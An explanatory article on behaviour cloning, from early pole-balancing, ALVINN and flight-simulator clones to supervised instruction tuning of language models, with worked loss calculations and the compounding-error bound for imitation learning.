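# Behaviour cloning and the instruction tuning of language models

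## What is behaviour cloning, and where did it come from?

Behaviour cloning, or behavioural cloning, is a method for training a machine to do a task by copying someone who can already do it. An engineer records what a skilled person does and in what circumstances. A learning program then fits a rule that gives the same response in the same circumstances. Researchers developed the method mostly between the 1960s and the 1990s, by training machines to balance poles, drive a van and fly a simulated plane. Developers of language models now use the same procedure, called instruction tuning, to turn a model that continues text into one that follows instructions.

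### The basic terms

In a car with a camera behind the windscreen and a person at the wheel, the *state* is whatever the steering decision can depend on, here the current camera image. The *action* is the direction in which the person steers. A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. For an image of a road bending gently left, it might assign 70 per cent to a slight left turn, 25 per cent to straight ahead and 5 per cent to all other directions.

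Each steering action changes what the camera sees next, so a drive is a sequence of alternating images and steering actions. The full sequence is a *trajectory*, and the number of steps in it is the *horizon*. At 25 images a second, a 90-second drive has a horizon of 2,250. The *expert* is the person whose driving the machine copies, whether or not they drive well. A *reward* is a number that scores how well the drive is going, such as one point for every second the car stays in its lane.

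Behaviour cloning uses all of these except the reward. The engineer cuts the recording into pairs (s, a), each holding an image and the steering that went with it, and hands them to a supervised learning program, which treats them just as a handwriting recogniser treats pictures of digits and their labels. Write π_θ(a | s) for the probability that a policy with adjustable parameters θ gives to action a in state s. Training then looks for the θ that maximises

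Σ log π_θ(a_i | s_i), summed over all recorded pairs i.

The objective is to make the expert's recorded actions as probable as possible. For a policy that gives a single action for each state, Urbančič and Bratko (1995), in *Vedenjsko kloniranje z metodami strojnega učenja* (Slovenian for "behavioural cloning with machine-learning methods"), write the problem more simply as Action = f(State) and leave the learning program to find f. Neither formula includes where the car ended up. Each pair of state and action counts separately, and the learner never drives the car during training.

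Behaviour cloning uses no reward, whether given or inferred. Textbooks often discuss it in their chapters on reinforcement learning, and the two share the vocabulary of states, actions and policies, but a reinforcement learner tries out actions for itself and changes its policy to collect more reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from recordings of an expert, as behaviour cloning does, but uses them to infer what reward the expert seems to be pursuing, and usually then looks for a policy that scores well on it. The people who developed behaviour cloning were mostly trying to solve a problem in control engineering.

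### Modelling the operator instead of the plant

Control engineers traditionally design a controller from a mathematical model of the system they want to control. Urbančič and Bratko list the cases where this fails: nobody knows the system well enough, an accurate model would take too long or cost too much, or the system is strongly nonlinear or changes over time. Skilled operators still run many such systems by hand, so one can model the operator instead of the system. *Behavioural Cloning*, a page from the University of New South Wales group that did much of the later work, recommends the method for tasks "for which classical control theory is inadequate".

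Operators mostly can't state the rules they follow. A crane driver, for example, does not notice many of his own reactions and can explain even fewer. Sammut (1996), in *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning*, calls such skills "sub-cognitive", meaning that they demand a high degree of skill but people exercise them without thinking. Recording operators' behaviour avoids the need for them to explain it.

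Behaviour cloning also grew out of rule induction, in which a program derives explicit if-then rules from examples. Its champion was Donald Michie, a wartime codebreaker at Bletchley Park who later founded Edinburgh's department of machine intelligence. The University of Edinburgh's *Curriculum Vitae* of Michie presents induction from examples as his way past the main obstacle in building expert systems, which was that getting experts to put their intuition into words was slow and often hopeless.

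The first tasks were much simpler than operating a crane. A pole is hinged to a cart on a short track, and the controller can push the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. Donaldson in 1960 and Widrow and Smith in 1964 built pole balancers that learned by imitating a teacher. In 1969, Roger Chambers and Michie followed with a program called BOXES, which sorted situations into boxes. While a person balanced the pole, BOXES counted their left and right pushes in each box. When it controlled the cart itself, it applied the push with the higher count for the current box.

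Chambers and Michie argued that such a program could do better than its trainer, in a passage that Michie quotes at length in *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills* (1995). People are inconsistent, and in a real-time task one false step can end the run. Suppose a person pushes the correct way in some box four times out of five. The program follows the majority, so it pushes the correct way every time, and the human's errors are "averaged out". Later workers called this the clean-up effect. It removes only minority errors, so if the person pushes the wrong way in some box more often than not, the program will always push the wrong way there.

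Chambers and Michie also ran BOXES as a trial-and-error learner with reinforcement. Behaviour cloning and reinforcement learning were therefore closely associated from the start, so it is somewhat understandable that people confuse them.

The name dates from the early 1990s, some twenty years after Michie and Chambers had used the method. Michie, Michael Bain and Jean Hayes-Michie returned to pole balancing in a 1990 chapter, "Cognitive models from subcognitive skills", and found the clean-up effect again. Urbančič and Bratko credit Michie with proposing and naming the method, citing that chapter and one from 1993. In the abstract of the later chapter, published in *Knowledge, Learning and Machine Intelligence*, Michie (1993) writes of "clones" recovered from behavioural traces, with the word still in quotation marks.

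### ALVINN

Neural-network researchers reached the same idea in a different way. ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) was a small network that steered the Navlab, a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Only its later versions learned to imitate a human driver, though ALVINN is known as the classic early example of doing so. Dean Pomerleau trained the original version, described in *ALVINN* (1988), on 1,200 computer-drawn road scenes. The correct answer for each scene was calculated rather than taken from a human driver, and was the curve that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. The network then drove the van 400 metres along a wooded campus path in sunny weather, at half a metre per second.

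Generating the simulated road scenes was the bottleneck. A set of scenes took about six hours of computer time, a network trained on gentle bends went wrong on sharp ones, and multi-lane or off-road driving would have needed a far more elaborate scene generator. So by 1990 Pomerleau was training the network while a person drove, a method he called training "on-the-fly" in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. The network received the current camera image as input and the driver's current steering direction as the desired output. This is behaviour cloning in its basic form, though he did not use the term.

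The network was tiny even by the standards of the day. An image of 30 by 32 pixels fed 960 input units, these fed 5 hidden units, and the hidden units fed 30 output units, one for each steering direction from sharp left to sharp right. That makes fewer than 5,000 connections. Pomerleau did not train it to switch on one output and switch off the rest. He asked for a hill of activation around the driver's direction, with the target for unit i set at

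x_i = exp(−d_i² / 10),

where d_i is the unit's distance from the direction in which the driver was steering. Two nearly identical pictures of a road then call for two nearly identical outputs, which is easier to learn than an abrupt jump from one unit to its neighbour. Pomerleau, in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991), notes that one can read the hill as a probability distribution over steering directions. It is very nearly a policy in the sense defined above.

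He had already pointed out the problem with this scheme in 1988, before he tried it. A competent driver keeps to the middle of the road, so the recording contains thousands of pictures taken from there and none taken from a metre too far left, with the driver steering back to the right. But the network copies the driver imperfectly and will sooner or later drift off centre. It then receives a picture unlike any in its training set, just when the steering matters most. Better driving by the expert makes this worse, because a flawless driver supplies no examples of recovery.

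Pomerleau generated the missing pictures in software rather than asking the driver to swerve on purpose. In the 1991 version, the software shifted each camera image seven times to the left and seven to the right, in steps of 25 centimetres, so that the van appeared to be up to 1.75 metres from its true position. To keep the perspective right, it moved the near part of the road more than the far part. The 1990 version drew its shifts at random, up to 1.25 metres either way, and also rotated the view by up to six degrees. Pomerleau used a simple geometrical model to give each new picture a steering label. The correct direction was the one that would cancel the added displacement and bring the van to the point the person had been steering towards, a fixed distance ahead.

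So one image became fifteen, and for fourteen of them no human had performed the action paired with the image. ALVINN learned to recover from bad positions using these examples, which were computed from geometry. This method requires a way to compute how the world would look from a state the expert never visited, and a way to compute what the expert should do there. Both are possible on a flat road.

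Long straight stretches caused a separate problem, because the network received hundreds of near-identical images in a row and would lose what it had learned about bends and start steering straight ahead. Pomerleau therefore kept a store of 200 training images. In the 1991 version, each batch of fifteen new images replaced the ten that the network already handled best and five others picked at random. The random replacements gradually removed images from moments when the driver had briefly steered wrongly.

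Training took about 50 rounds of this, or about five minutes of driving at 4 miles per hour, which covered roughly a third of a mile. Afterwards the network could steer along stretches it had never seen, in varied weather, at up to 20 miles per hour. That was the van's top speed and more than twice as fast as any other sensor-based system had driven it. Pomerleau trained separate networks for a dirt access road, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a lined two-lane highway. They drove for up to half a mile, until the road ended or they reached a difficult junction. He reports these distances and speeds but not how often a person had to take the wheel.

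Pomerleau did describe one failure. He trained a network on a poorly defined dirt road with a distinct ditch along its right side. It drove well in that direction but swerved from one side of the road to the other on the way back, when the ditch was on its left. He examined the hidden units and found that they detected the road only weakly and relied heavily on the ditch. He concluded that his networks tended to rely on any image feature that consistently accompanied the correct steering. Shifting the images sideways does not solve this problem, because the ditch moves with everything else. His only remedy was to train on more varied driving.

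### Learning to fly

In "Learning to Fly" (1992), Claude Sammut, Scott Hurst, Dana Kedzier and Michie applied cloning to flying. They modified a flight simulator to log the aircraft's state whenever the pilot moved the stick or changed the thrust or flaps. Bain and Sammut (1999) describe the experiment in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, first presented at an Oxford workshop in 1995. Three people each flew the same plan 30 times: take off, climb to 2,000 feet, level out, turn right, turn back left, line up with the runway, descend and land. Each flight produced up to 1,000 control actions, for a total of about 90,000. Each record held about twenty values, including airspeed, altitude, compass heading, the angles of the nose and wings, and the control settings.

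The team used C4.5, a program that builds decision trees, which are nested if-then tests. They split the flight into seven stages and built a separate tree for each of the four controls in each stage, making 28 trees per pilot. A take-off tree for the elevator, the surface that raises or lowers the nose, was short enough to read: if the nose angle is 4 or less and the aircraft is moving, pull the stick well back; otherwise, hold it level.

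A pilot responds a second or more after whatever prompted the response, so the team paired each action with the aircraft's state slightly earlier and built the same lag into the autopilot. Under the autopilot, the nose angle had usually reached about 11 degrees by the time the stick came level after take-off, close to the pilot's own value.

The resulting autopilots flew the whole circuit very smoothly, including the landing. This was the clean-up effect again, because pruning the trees removed the pilots' slips and the corrections that followed them. Bain and Sammut print the track of a complete flight as evidence but give no success rate. The clones also had a good deal of help, as people had divided the flight into stages and hand-written code switched from one stage to the next.

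The team also built a separate autopilot for each pilot. One pilot holds altitude with the throttle and another with small movements of the elevator. Both methods work, but a decision tree built from both pilots' records may reproduce neither. Michie reports that the best clones in every domain came from a single person's records.

### Brittle clones

By the mid-1990s researchers had cloned human operators in four domains: balancing a pole, flying, scheduling telephone lines and controlling a simulated container crane. In each domain they obtained clones that did the task, and at least one clone outperformed the operator it copied in some respect. They also reported that success depended heavily on the settings of the learning program, and that the same data might or might not yield a working clone. Even working clones were easily disrupted. Urbančič and Bratko write that in flying and crane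 control a slightly different starting state could be a serious problem, and Bain and Sammut say that in a situation outside the range of its training data "the clone can fail entirely".

Why? Urbančič and Bratko offer two explanations. The recordings cover the space of possible situations thinly, which is Pomerleau's problem again. They put more weight on the other one: a clone reacts to each state as it comes, without any representation of what the operator was trying to achieve or of what causes what, and so has nothing to fall back on when the state is new. ALVINN seems to me-too cases of thin coverage the better witness, since it was just as reactive as any flight clone and recovered well enough once it had pictures to learn from. But the labels on those pictures came from someone who knew that the aim was to get back on course, so the goal had entered through the data. The two explanations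 are harder to separate than they look. (Theorists later proved how fast a clone's small errors can build up over a run, and their argument needs only the lack of coverage.)

A program called Polecat shows the missing goal more clearly. It used the cart and pole again, but scored players mainly on how often they drove the cart across the middle of the track. An expert played many games, and the program built a decision tree from the records. The resulting clone stayed near the middle, as the expert had, and kept the pole steadier than the expert did. But it scored badly because it left out the expert's small wobbles and the pushes that corrected them, which had been carrying the cart back and forth across the middle. Michie asks, "How could it be so stupid?" and answers that nobody had told it the object of the exercise. The training included no reward, so there was no way to tell it.

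### Putting the goals back

Most of the repairs that followed put back some of what pure imitation leaves out. Bain and Sammut split the learning problem in two in a system called GRAIL. From the pilot's records it learned one set of rules for goals, such as the nose angle to aim for at a given height and distance from the runway, and another for effects, such as how fast the nose rises for a given elevator setting. In flight the program worked out the current goal and then looked up the control setting that would bring it about. The rules became much shorter and needed far fewer flights:

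| Stage | Lines of code, direct cloning | Lines of code, GRAIL | Flights used, direct cloning | Flights used, GRAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off | 221 | 65 | 30 | 1 |
| Landing | 8,542 | 680 | 30 | 5 |

The saving in data is smaller than the difference in flight counts, because GRAIL sampled each flight five times a second while the older system logged only changes of control. GRAIL also had not matched the older clone at landing. Bain and Sammut had some reason to think it was more robust, but said they had not yet shown it. In *Problem Decomposition for Behavioural Cloning* (2000), Suc and Bratko later split the problem similarly, into the path the operator follows and the dynamics of the machine, and found that this usually worked better than direct cloning.

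In Parvaz, another system from the Sydney group, a trainer watched the autopilot fly. When the aircraft left the desired path, the trainer could pause the flight and correct the rules, or take over the controls and show the right response. Demonstrations now began in situations caused by the autopilot's own mistakes, which recordings of good flying leave out. Some trainers could state rules for most of the flight but preferred to demonstrate the hard parts, especially landing.

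The flight researchers later used reward as well as imitation. Morales and Sammut (2004), in *Learning to Fly by Combining Reinforcement Learning with Behavioural Cloning*, used both on the task that Sammut and his colleagues had first tackled by imitation alone twelve years earlier.

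## How does instruction tuning clone behaviour?

A language model writes its reply one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the program running it picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Developers first *pretrain* the model to predict how documents continue, using a huge body of text, much of it from the web. For instruction tuning, they then collect instructions with a good response to each, and train the model to give the tokens of those responses a high probability. Pomerleau did much the same with the van, using steering directions instead of tokens.

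### Text as states and actions

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, spell out the correspondence. The state is the prompt x together with the response so far, the action is the next token, and the trajectory is the complete response. The model itself is the policy. If a response has T tokens y_1, …, y_T, its horizon is T, and the model gives it a probability equal to the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

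π_θ(y | x) = π_θ(y_1 | x) · π_θ(y_2 | x, y_1) · … · π_θ(y_T | x, y_1, …, y_{T−1})

The last token is usually a special marker that ends the response. This marker is also an action, so the model has to learn from its demonstrations when to stop as well as what to write.

ALVINN steered from the current camera image alone, while a language model's state is the whole conversation, up to the length limit of its input. A language model's next state is also easier to predict. When the model adds "Paris" to a reply, the new state is certain to be the old text followed by "Paris". On a road, the next image depends on the wind, the surface and other drivers as well as on the steering.

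The next state is no longer certain once a user replies or a tool the model has called adds its output to the text. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a model to answer questions with a text-only web browser, an environment they describe as unpredictable. When the model issues a search, the results become part of the next state. Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style*, call the browser "effectively deterministic" in their setting. But their agent sees only the rendered page, without the hidden session and site data that help determine what a click will do, so it can't always predict the next page.

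With agents like these, it is often convenient to count a whole command, such as a search or a click, as one action. A WebGPT episode then has a horizon of up to 100 browsing actions, although the model writes each one as several tokens.

### The loss

Developers call the training procedure supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. For a prompt x and a reference response y*, it minimises

L(θ) = −Σ log π_θ(y*_t | x, y*_1, …, y*_{t−1}), summed over t = 1, …, T.

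This is the behaviour cloning objective from the driving example, with its sign reversed and tokens in place of actions. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the *nat*.

The sum covers only the response. The prompt affects every term, because the model conditions on it, but no term rewards the model for predicting the prompt. The user's words are part of the situation, not the expert's behaviour, just as ALVINN did not need to learn to draw roads. In some models, the architecture ensures this. T0, an early instruction-tuned model, has one component that reads the input and another that writes the output, so, as Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021) write in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, "it is never trained to generate the input". Most current models read the prompt and the response as one string, so developers apply a *mask*, which sets the loss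 to zero on every token that the model should not imitate.

Masking can exclude most of the training tokens from the loss. *SoFT* (2026) describes a corpus of recorded agent runs, full of tool descriptions and tool output, in which 7.3 million of 53.6 million tokens (about 14 per cent) count towards the loss. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) report in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* that their agents did worse when trained on tool responses as well as on the model's own turns.

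Suppose the prompt is "Name the capital of Australia" and the reference response has three tokens: "Canberra", a full stop and the end marker. The model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, each on the assumption that the earlier ones are already in place. The loss is

−ln 0.5 − ln 0.8 − ln 0.9 = 0.693 + 0.223 + 0.105 = 1.02 nats.

The probability of the whole response is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36, or e^(−1.02). Lowering the loss is therefore the same as raising the probability of the reference response.

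The training program lowers the loss by gradient descent. A language model computes a score for each token and converts the scores to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. The slope of the loss with respect to a token's score is p − 1 for the reference token and p for every other token, where p is the token's current probability. One step downhill raises the score of the reference token in proportion to 1 − p, and lowers each other score in proportion to its own p. If the vocabulary had only three candidates for the first position, a step of size 1 taken directly on the scores would have this effect:

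| First token | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.50 | +0.50 | 0.68 |
| The | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.18 |
| Sydney | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.14 |

The loss on this token falls from 0.69 to 0.38 nats. Real training takes much smaller steps and changes the network's weights. All predictions depend on the same weights, so a step for one example also changes what the model does with others.

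The token "The" could have begun a correct answer, "The capital is Canberra", but the training step still lowers its probability. It lowers the probability of "The" more than that of "Sydney" because the model had given "The" a higher probability. Pomerleau gave ALVINN partial credit for steering close to the driver's direction. The standard SFT loss gives no partial credit, so a correct answer worded differently from the demonstration counts as a mistake.

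### Teacher forcing

To compute the second term of the loss, the training program gives the model the prompt followed by "Canberra", even though the model on its own would have written "Sydney" one time in five. Training each prediction on the reference text in this way is called *teacher forcing*. It is very efficient because the program has the whole response in advance and can compute the predictions for all positions at once.

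The drawback is that the model practises only on prefixes that the expert wrote. Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, call this a "comfort zone", in which the model never has to recover from an error. Behaviour cloning has the same problem in driving when the expert never leaves the middle of the road, and so never shows how to return to it.

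Shen and colleagues also object that the loss gives equal weight to every token. They argue that common words and stock phrases use up the training effort before the model has learned the few tokens on which the reasoning depends. The arithmetic above only partly supports this. A token that already has a probability of 0.9 raises its score by just 0.1 times the step size, so easy tokens can dominate only if there are many of them. In corrections that a large model had written for a smaller one, Ishmam and Marino found that the loss fell mainly on the large model's unfamiliar wording, while the tokens of the corrected action accounted for only a few per cent of it. Both criticisms imply that the most important tokens get too little of the training effort, though they differ about which tokens get too much.

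### Old datasets with new instructions

The earliest large instruction-tuning datasets contained no recordings of people following instructions. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) took 62 existing research datasets, covering tasks such as translation, sentiment classification and reading comprehension. For each dataset, they wrote ten templates that turned an example into an instruction and a response. A film review labelled "positive" might become a question about the reviewer's opinion, with the answer "positive". Up to three of the ten templates reversed the task, for instance by asking for a review to match the label. The team then created FLAN by fine-tuning a Google model of 137 billion parameters for 30,000 steps, which took about 60 hours.

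Wei and colleagues wanted to know whether their instruction-tuned model, FLAN, would follow instructions for kinds of task it had not been trained on. To test it on translation, for example, they left all the translation data out of training, and they trained a separate model for each kind of task they tested. With its best templates, FLAN did better than GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model saw worked examples. Models trained on inputs and outputs without instructions did much worse on the untrained tasks. Instruction tuning made models of 8 billion parameters and smaller worse at tasks they had not been trained on. It also did little for tasks that amount to finishing a sentence, where a pretrained model hardly needs an instruction.

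Webson and colleagues built T0 at about the same time along similar lines. They invited the research community to write prompt templates, and 36 people contributed to a collection of 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets. T0 has 11 billion parameters, about a sixteenth as many as GPT-3, but it matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from kinds of task left out of its training. Training on more prompts per dataset also made it less sensitive to how a request was worded.

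In the FLAN and T0 training data, the person closest to an expert is whoever first labelled the film review or translated the sentence, and that person never saw the instruction. The data resembles ALVINN's shifted camera images, which also paired an artificial state with an action that no one had taken in that state.

### Recorded browsing: WebGPT

WebGPT was much closer to the older work on cloning and used its vocabulary. Nakano and colleagues list "behavior cloning" as the first of their training methods and define it as supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations. A pretrained model could not use their browser because it had not learned the commands, so they hired contractors to research and answer questions with it. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They collected 6,209 demonstrations at an average of about 15 minutes each, or some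 1,500 hours of work. They then fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 to issue the commands that the contractors had issued.

Nakano and colleagues took care to give the contractors and the model generally the same information and commands. The main exception was that the model's text included a summary of its past actions, which it needed because it kept no memory from one command to the next.

The final system also used a *reward model*, a second network that Nakano and colleagues trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. The cloned model wrote 64 answers to each question, and the system kept the one that the reward model scored highest. People preferred these answers to the cloned model's single answers 68 per cent of the time, and to the contractors' own answers 56 per cent of the time. Nakano and colleagues doubted that imitation alone could have got past 50 per cent against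 the contractors, though they allowed that a clone might act less noisily than the people it copied, which is the clean-up effect described earlier.

### Written demonstrations: InstructGPT

OpenAI's InstructGPT made supervised fine-tuning the usual first step in turning a pretrained model into an assistant. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly for how well they handled sensitive requests, and asked them to write the response a model should give. The instructions for training data put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, while those for the final evaluations put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

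The supervised training set had 12,725 prompts. Contractors wrote 11,295 of them, because few customers were yet sending GPT-3 instruction-like prompts, and the other 1,430 came from customers. There were fewer distinct tasks than prompts, since the team turned some instructions into several training items by changing the accompanying examples. Most of the demonstrations were short, and the median response to a contractor-written prompt was 18 tokens long.

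The team trained for 16 epochs, an epoch being one pass through the data. Validation loss, measured on demonstrations held back from training, began to rise after the first epoch. This is the standard sign that a model is memorising its training examples, and training usually stops there. The team continued because further epochs improved both the score from a reward model and human ratings. They chose the final version by its reward-model score, which they found predicted human preferences better than validation loss did. Nakano and colleagues had seen the same pattern in WebGPT and had stopped after two to five epochs.

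Neither paper explains the gap, but the Canberra example suggests a reason. Validation loss measures how probable the model makes one contractor's exact words. As training goes on, the model puts more probability on its own phrasing, so the loss grows on held-out answers that are worded differently, even though the model's most likely answer may still be improving. Ouyang and colleagues therefore needed a model of human preferences to decide when to stop training, although the loss itself contains no reward.

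People preferred the supervised models to GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen prompt with examples, and they preferred the models trained with reinforcement learning to both. These supervised models were trained for 16 epochs and served only as a comparison. To prepare a model for reinforcement learning, the team instead fine-tuned for two epochs and mixed in 10 per cent pretraining data.

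Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples each from the FLAN and T0 collections. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, both versions lost more than two-thirds of comparisons with the model trained on the 12,725 demonstrations, despite having about eighty times as much data. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to the kinds of task in the datasets. Classification and question answering made up about 18 per cent of customers' requests, and open-ended writing and brainstorming about 57 per cent, but research datasets tend to contain tasks that a program can mark. The comparison somewhat favours the demonstrations, because the contractors who wrote them also did much of the judging.

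### When models write the demonstrations

Human demonstrations are slow and expensive to produce, and developers soon began to have language models write them. In *Self-Instruct* (2022), Yizhong Wang and colleagues started from 175 tasks written by people, prompted GPT-3 to invent more instructions and answer them, filtered the results and fine-tuned GPT-3 on what was left. A Stanford group followed in 2023 with Alpaca. They used one of OpenAI's instruction-following models to generate 52,000 demonstrations and fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a much smaller model from Meta, to imitate them. The expert in Self-Instruct was the model itself, and in Alpaca it was a stronger one. (Whether a student gains any real skill this way is a separate matter.)

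Models that reason at length before answering need demonstrations that people would rarely write. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Olmo 3 Think, which works through problems step by step, is fine-tuned on data that include synthetic examples with long "thinking traces", so it learns to produce the working as well as the answer.

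Developers also record models working as agents, and they can discard the runs that fail. Ishmam and Marino had a large model carry out web tasks, then trained a smaller model on only the successful runs, a step they called behaviour cloning. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) reports a similar experiment with two 120-billion-parameter models and 1,590 successful runs on programming tasks. In that experiment, the mask limited the loss to the actions, typically 79 tokens that close the reasoning and call one tool. The loss still includes no reward, but the model now copies only successful trajectories. Polecat's makers could likewise have given it information about the aim of the game by leaving out the expert's poor games, though this would still have given it no incentive to copy the useful wobbles.

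### Fine-tuning in current open recipes

Few companies publish their training data, but several open projects document every stage. Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that answers without a long thinking trace, goes through three stages after pretraining, starting with SFT. The second stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. The third is reinforcement learning, where some of the rewards come from using a program to check the model's answers.

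*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reuses the first two stages and reports that they contain 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 preference pairs. The largest SFT groups it lists include 302,406 examples from WildChat (a collection of chatbot conversations), 227,579 of tool use and 186,345 of Python programming. *WildTrace* (2026) reran the recipe on the 7-billion-parameter model, using two epochs of SFT. All post-training for the larger Olmo 3 Think, including repeated attempts at each stage, took about 9 of the project's 56 days of computing.

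Singhal and colleagues used much more data to train models from NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 family as software agents. Their full SFT run used 100 billion tokens, close to the point where more data stopped helping. InstructGPT's 16 epochs came to roughly 90 million tokens, including prompts, or about a thousandth as many. Very long SFT can also reduce how much a model later gains from reinforcement learning, which Singhal and colleagues give as a reason to limit it. They saw this effect in their own training, and several other groups have reported it.

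*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes another fully open pipeline, with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in that order. As datasets have grown, developers have needed fewer passes over them. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports the best results after about one and a half epochs. The developers of ZGCM-1, an open model for mathematics and web research, collected 20,217 research trajectories. *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports that the model was a worse agent when trained on agent data alone than when trained on both agent data and general instructions.

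### Where the comparison is loose

Unlike ALVINN, which started with no training on roads, a language model has already been trained for months to imitate people before instruction tuning begins. Pretraining minimises the same kind of sum, usually without a mask, over text by millions of writers, so one could reasonably call it behaviour cloning too. On that view, instruction tuning mainly changes whom the model imitates, from anyone who might have written a web page to someone who answers requests well. Pretraining also helps to explain how 6,000 demonstrations could be enough for WebGPT, since, as Nakano and colleagues point out, the model already had abilities such as reading comprehension.

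Pretraining and SFT were never sharply separated. Webson and colleagues note that some web pages are lists of trivia questions with answers, which are ready-made training data for question answering. Developers now mix the two stages on purpose. Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data and thinking traces into *midtraining*, an extra stage between pretraining and SFT, and *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) mentions SFT data in pretraining itself. Singhal and colleagues tested the effect by midtraining one model with recorded agent runs and another without them, then giving both the same SFT. The runs made up about a tenth of the midtraining data but accounted for most of the improvement on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix. Much of the cloning may therefore happen before SFT.

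The other loose fit is in how the expert produces the demonstration. A driver steers in real time and can't undo a mistake, whereas a contractor writing a demonstration for InstructGPT could look something up, delete a bad opening, or write the last sentence first. The training data contain only the finished text, and the loss treats it as a series of decisions made from left to right, each based on the words before it, though nobody made those decisions. The contractor may have known the conclusion before writing the first word, but the model has to choose the first word before it has written the conclusion.

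Recordings of people using software fit the original idea of behaviour cloning better. *Scalable Behaviour Cloning on Browser Using via Skill Distillation* (2026) argues for learning from how people browse, because their behaviour reflects knowledge of where to start on a site and when the task is done. Demonstrations written by a model also fit better. A teacher model chooses each token based on the text before it, so its responses are trajectories in the strict sense. But they include only the states that the teacher reached, and the student will eventually reach others.

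## Why do a clone's small errors compound?

A clone trains on states that the expert reached, but in use it acts in states that its own actions led to. The difference between the two sets of states is called *distribution shift*. Because a clone's mistakes affect its next input, one mistake can lead to others, and the total error can grow much faster than the length of the run, which is called *compounding error*. A handwriting recogniser doesn't cause distribution shift, because misreading one digit doesn't change which digit comes next.

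*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) identifies a feedback loop, in which each action affects the next input, as the root cause of several classic difficulties in the field. Pomerleau had encountered the problem with ALVINN and worked around it by shifting the camera images. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) calculated how much it can worsen performance.

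### The quadratic bound

Suppose a run lasts T steps and each step has a cost between 0 and 1, such as 0 for a car on the road and 1 for a car off it. Let J(π) be the expected total cost of a run under policy π, and let π* be the expert's policy, which always takes the same action in the same state. Let ε_t be the probability that the clone would choose a different action from the expert in the state the expert reaches at step t, and let ε be the average of ε_t over the run. An engineer can estimate ε from demonstrations held back from training.

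If mistakes had no effect on later steps, a run would contain Tε of them on average. Ross and Bagnell could guarantee only that

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + εT².

Their proof, slightly simplified, has four steps. In it, the expert and the clone start from the same place and meet the same chance events, such as gusts of wind and traffic.

1. As long as the clone chooses the same actions as the expert, the two are in the same state and pay the same cost.
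2. To part from the expert at step t, the clone must choose a different action in a state that the expert has reached. The probability of this is at most ε_t.
3. After that, the clone may be in states that no demonstration covers. Its error rate on the expert's states puts no limit on what it does there, so the proof assumes the worst: a cost of 1 at every remaining step, where the expert would have paid nothing. Including step t itself, that adds T − t + 1, which is never more than T.
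4. Multiplying each probability by T and adding up gives an extra cost of at most (ε_1 + … + ε_T) × T. The ε_t add up to Tε, so this is εT².

One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the clone can make its first mistake, and the other from the number of steps over which that mistake can hurt its performance.

The total penalty for a run cannot exceed T, so *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound as the smaller of T and εT². The bound is therefore informative only when ε is below 1/T. For a 90-second drive at 25 images a second, the clone would have to disagree with the expert less than once in 2,250 steps.

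### A fork in the road

No proof can improve the bound without further assumptions. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that Ross and Bagnell showed this with a problem that has only three states.

In one version, a car starts at a fork where the left turn leads to a good road and the right turn to a swamp. It can't turn back from either. The penalty is 1 for turning right and 1 for each later step in the swamp, and there is no penalty on the good road. The expert always turns left. The clone turns right with probability εT and otherwise copies the expert perfectly.

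The fork is one of the T steps, so the clone's average error on the expert's states is εT/T, or ε. But with probability εT all T of the clone's steps are bad, so its expected number of bad steps is exactly εT². If T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the clone agrees with the expert on 99.9 per cent of steps in the expert's runs, yet it ends up in the swamp in one run out of ten and averages 10 bad steps per run.

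*Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) uses a similar fork to show the same growth in tasks with no fixed end, where rewards count for less the later they come. In its example, the expert takes the better branch 90 per cent of the time and the clone 85 per cent, and that difference affects every later step.

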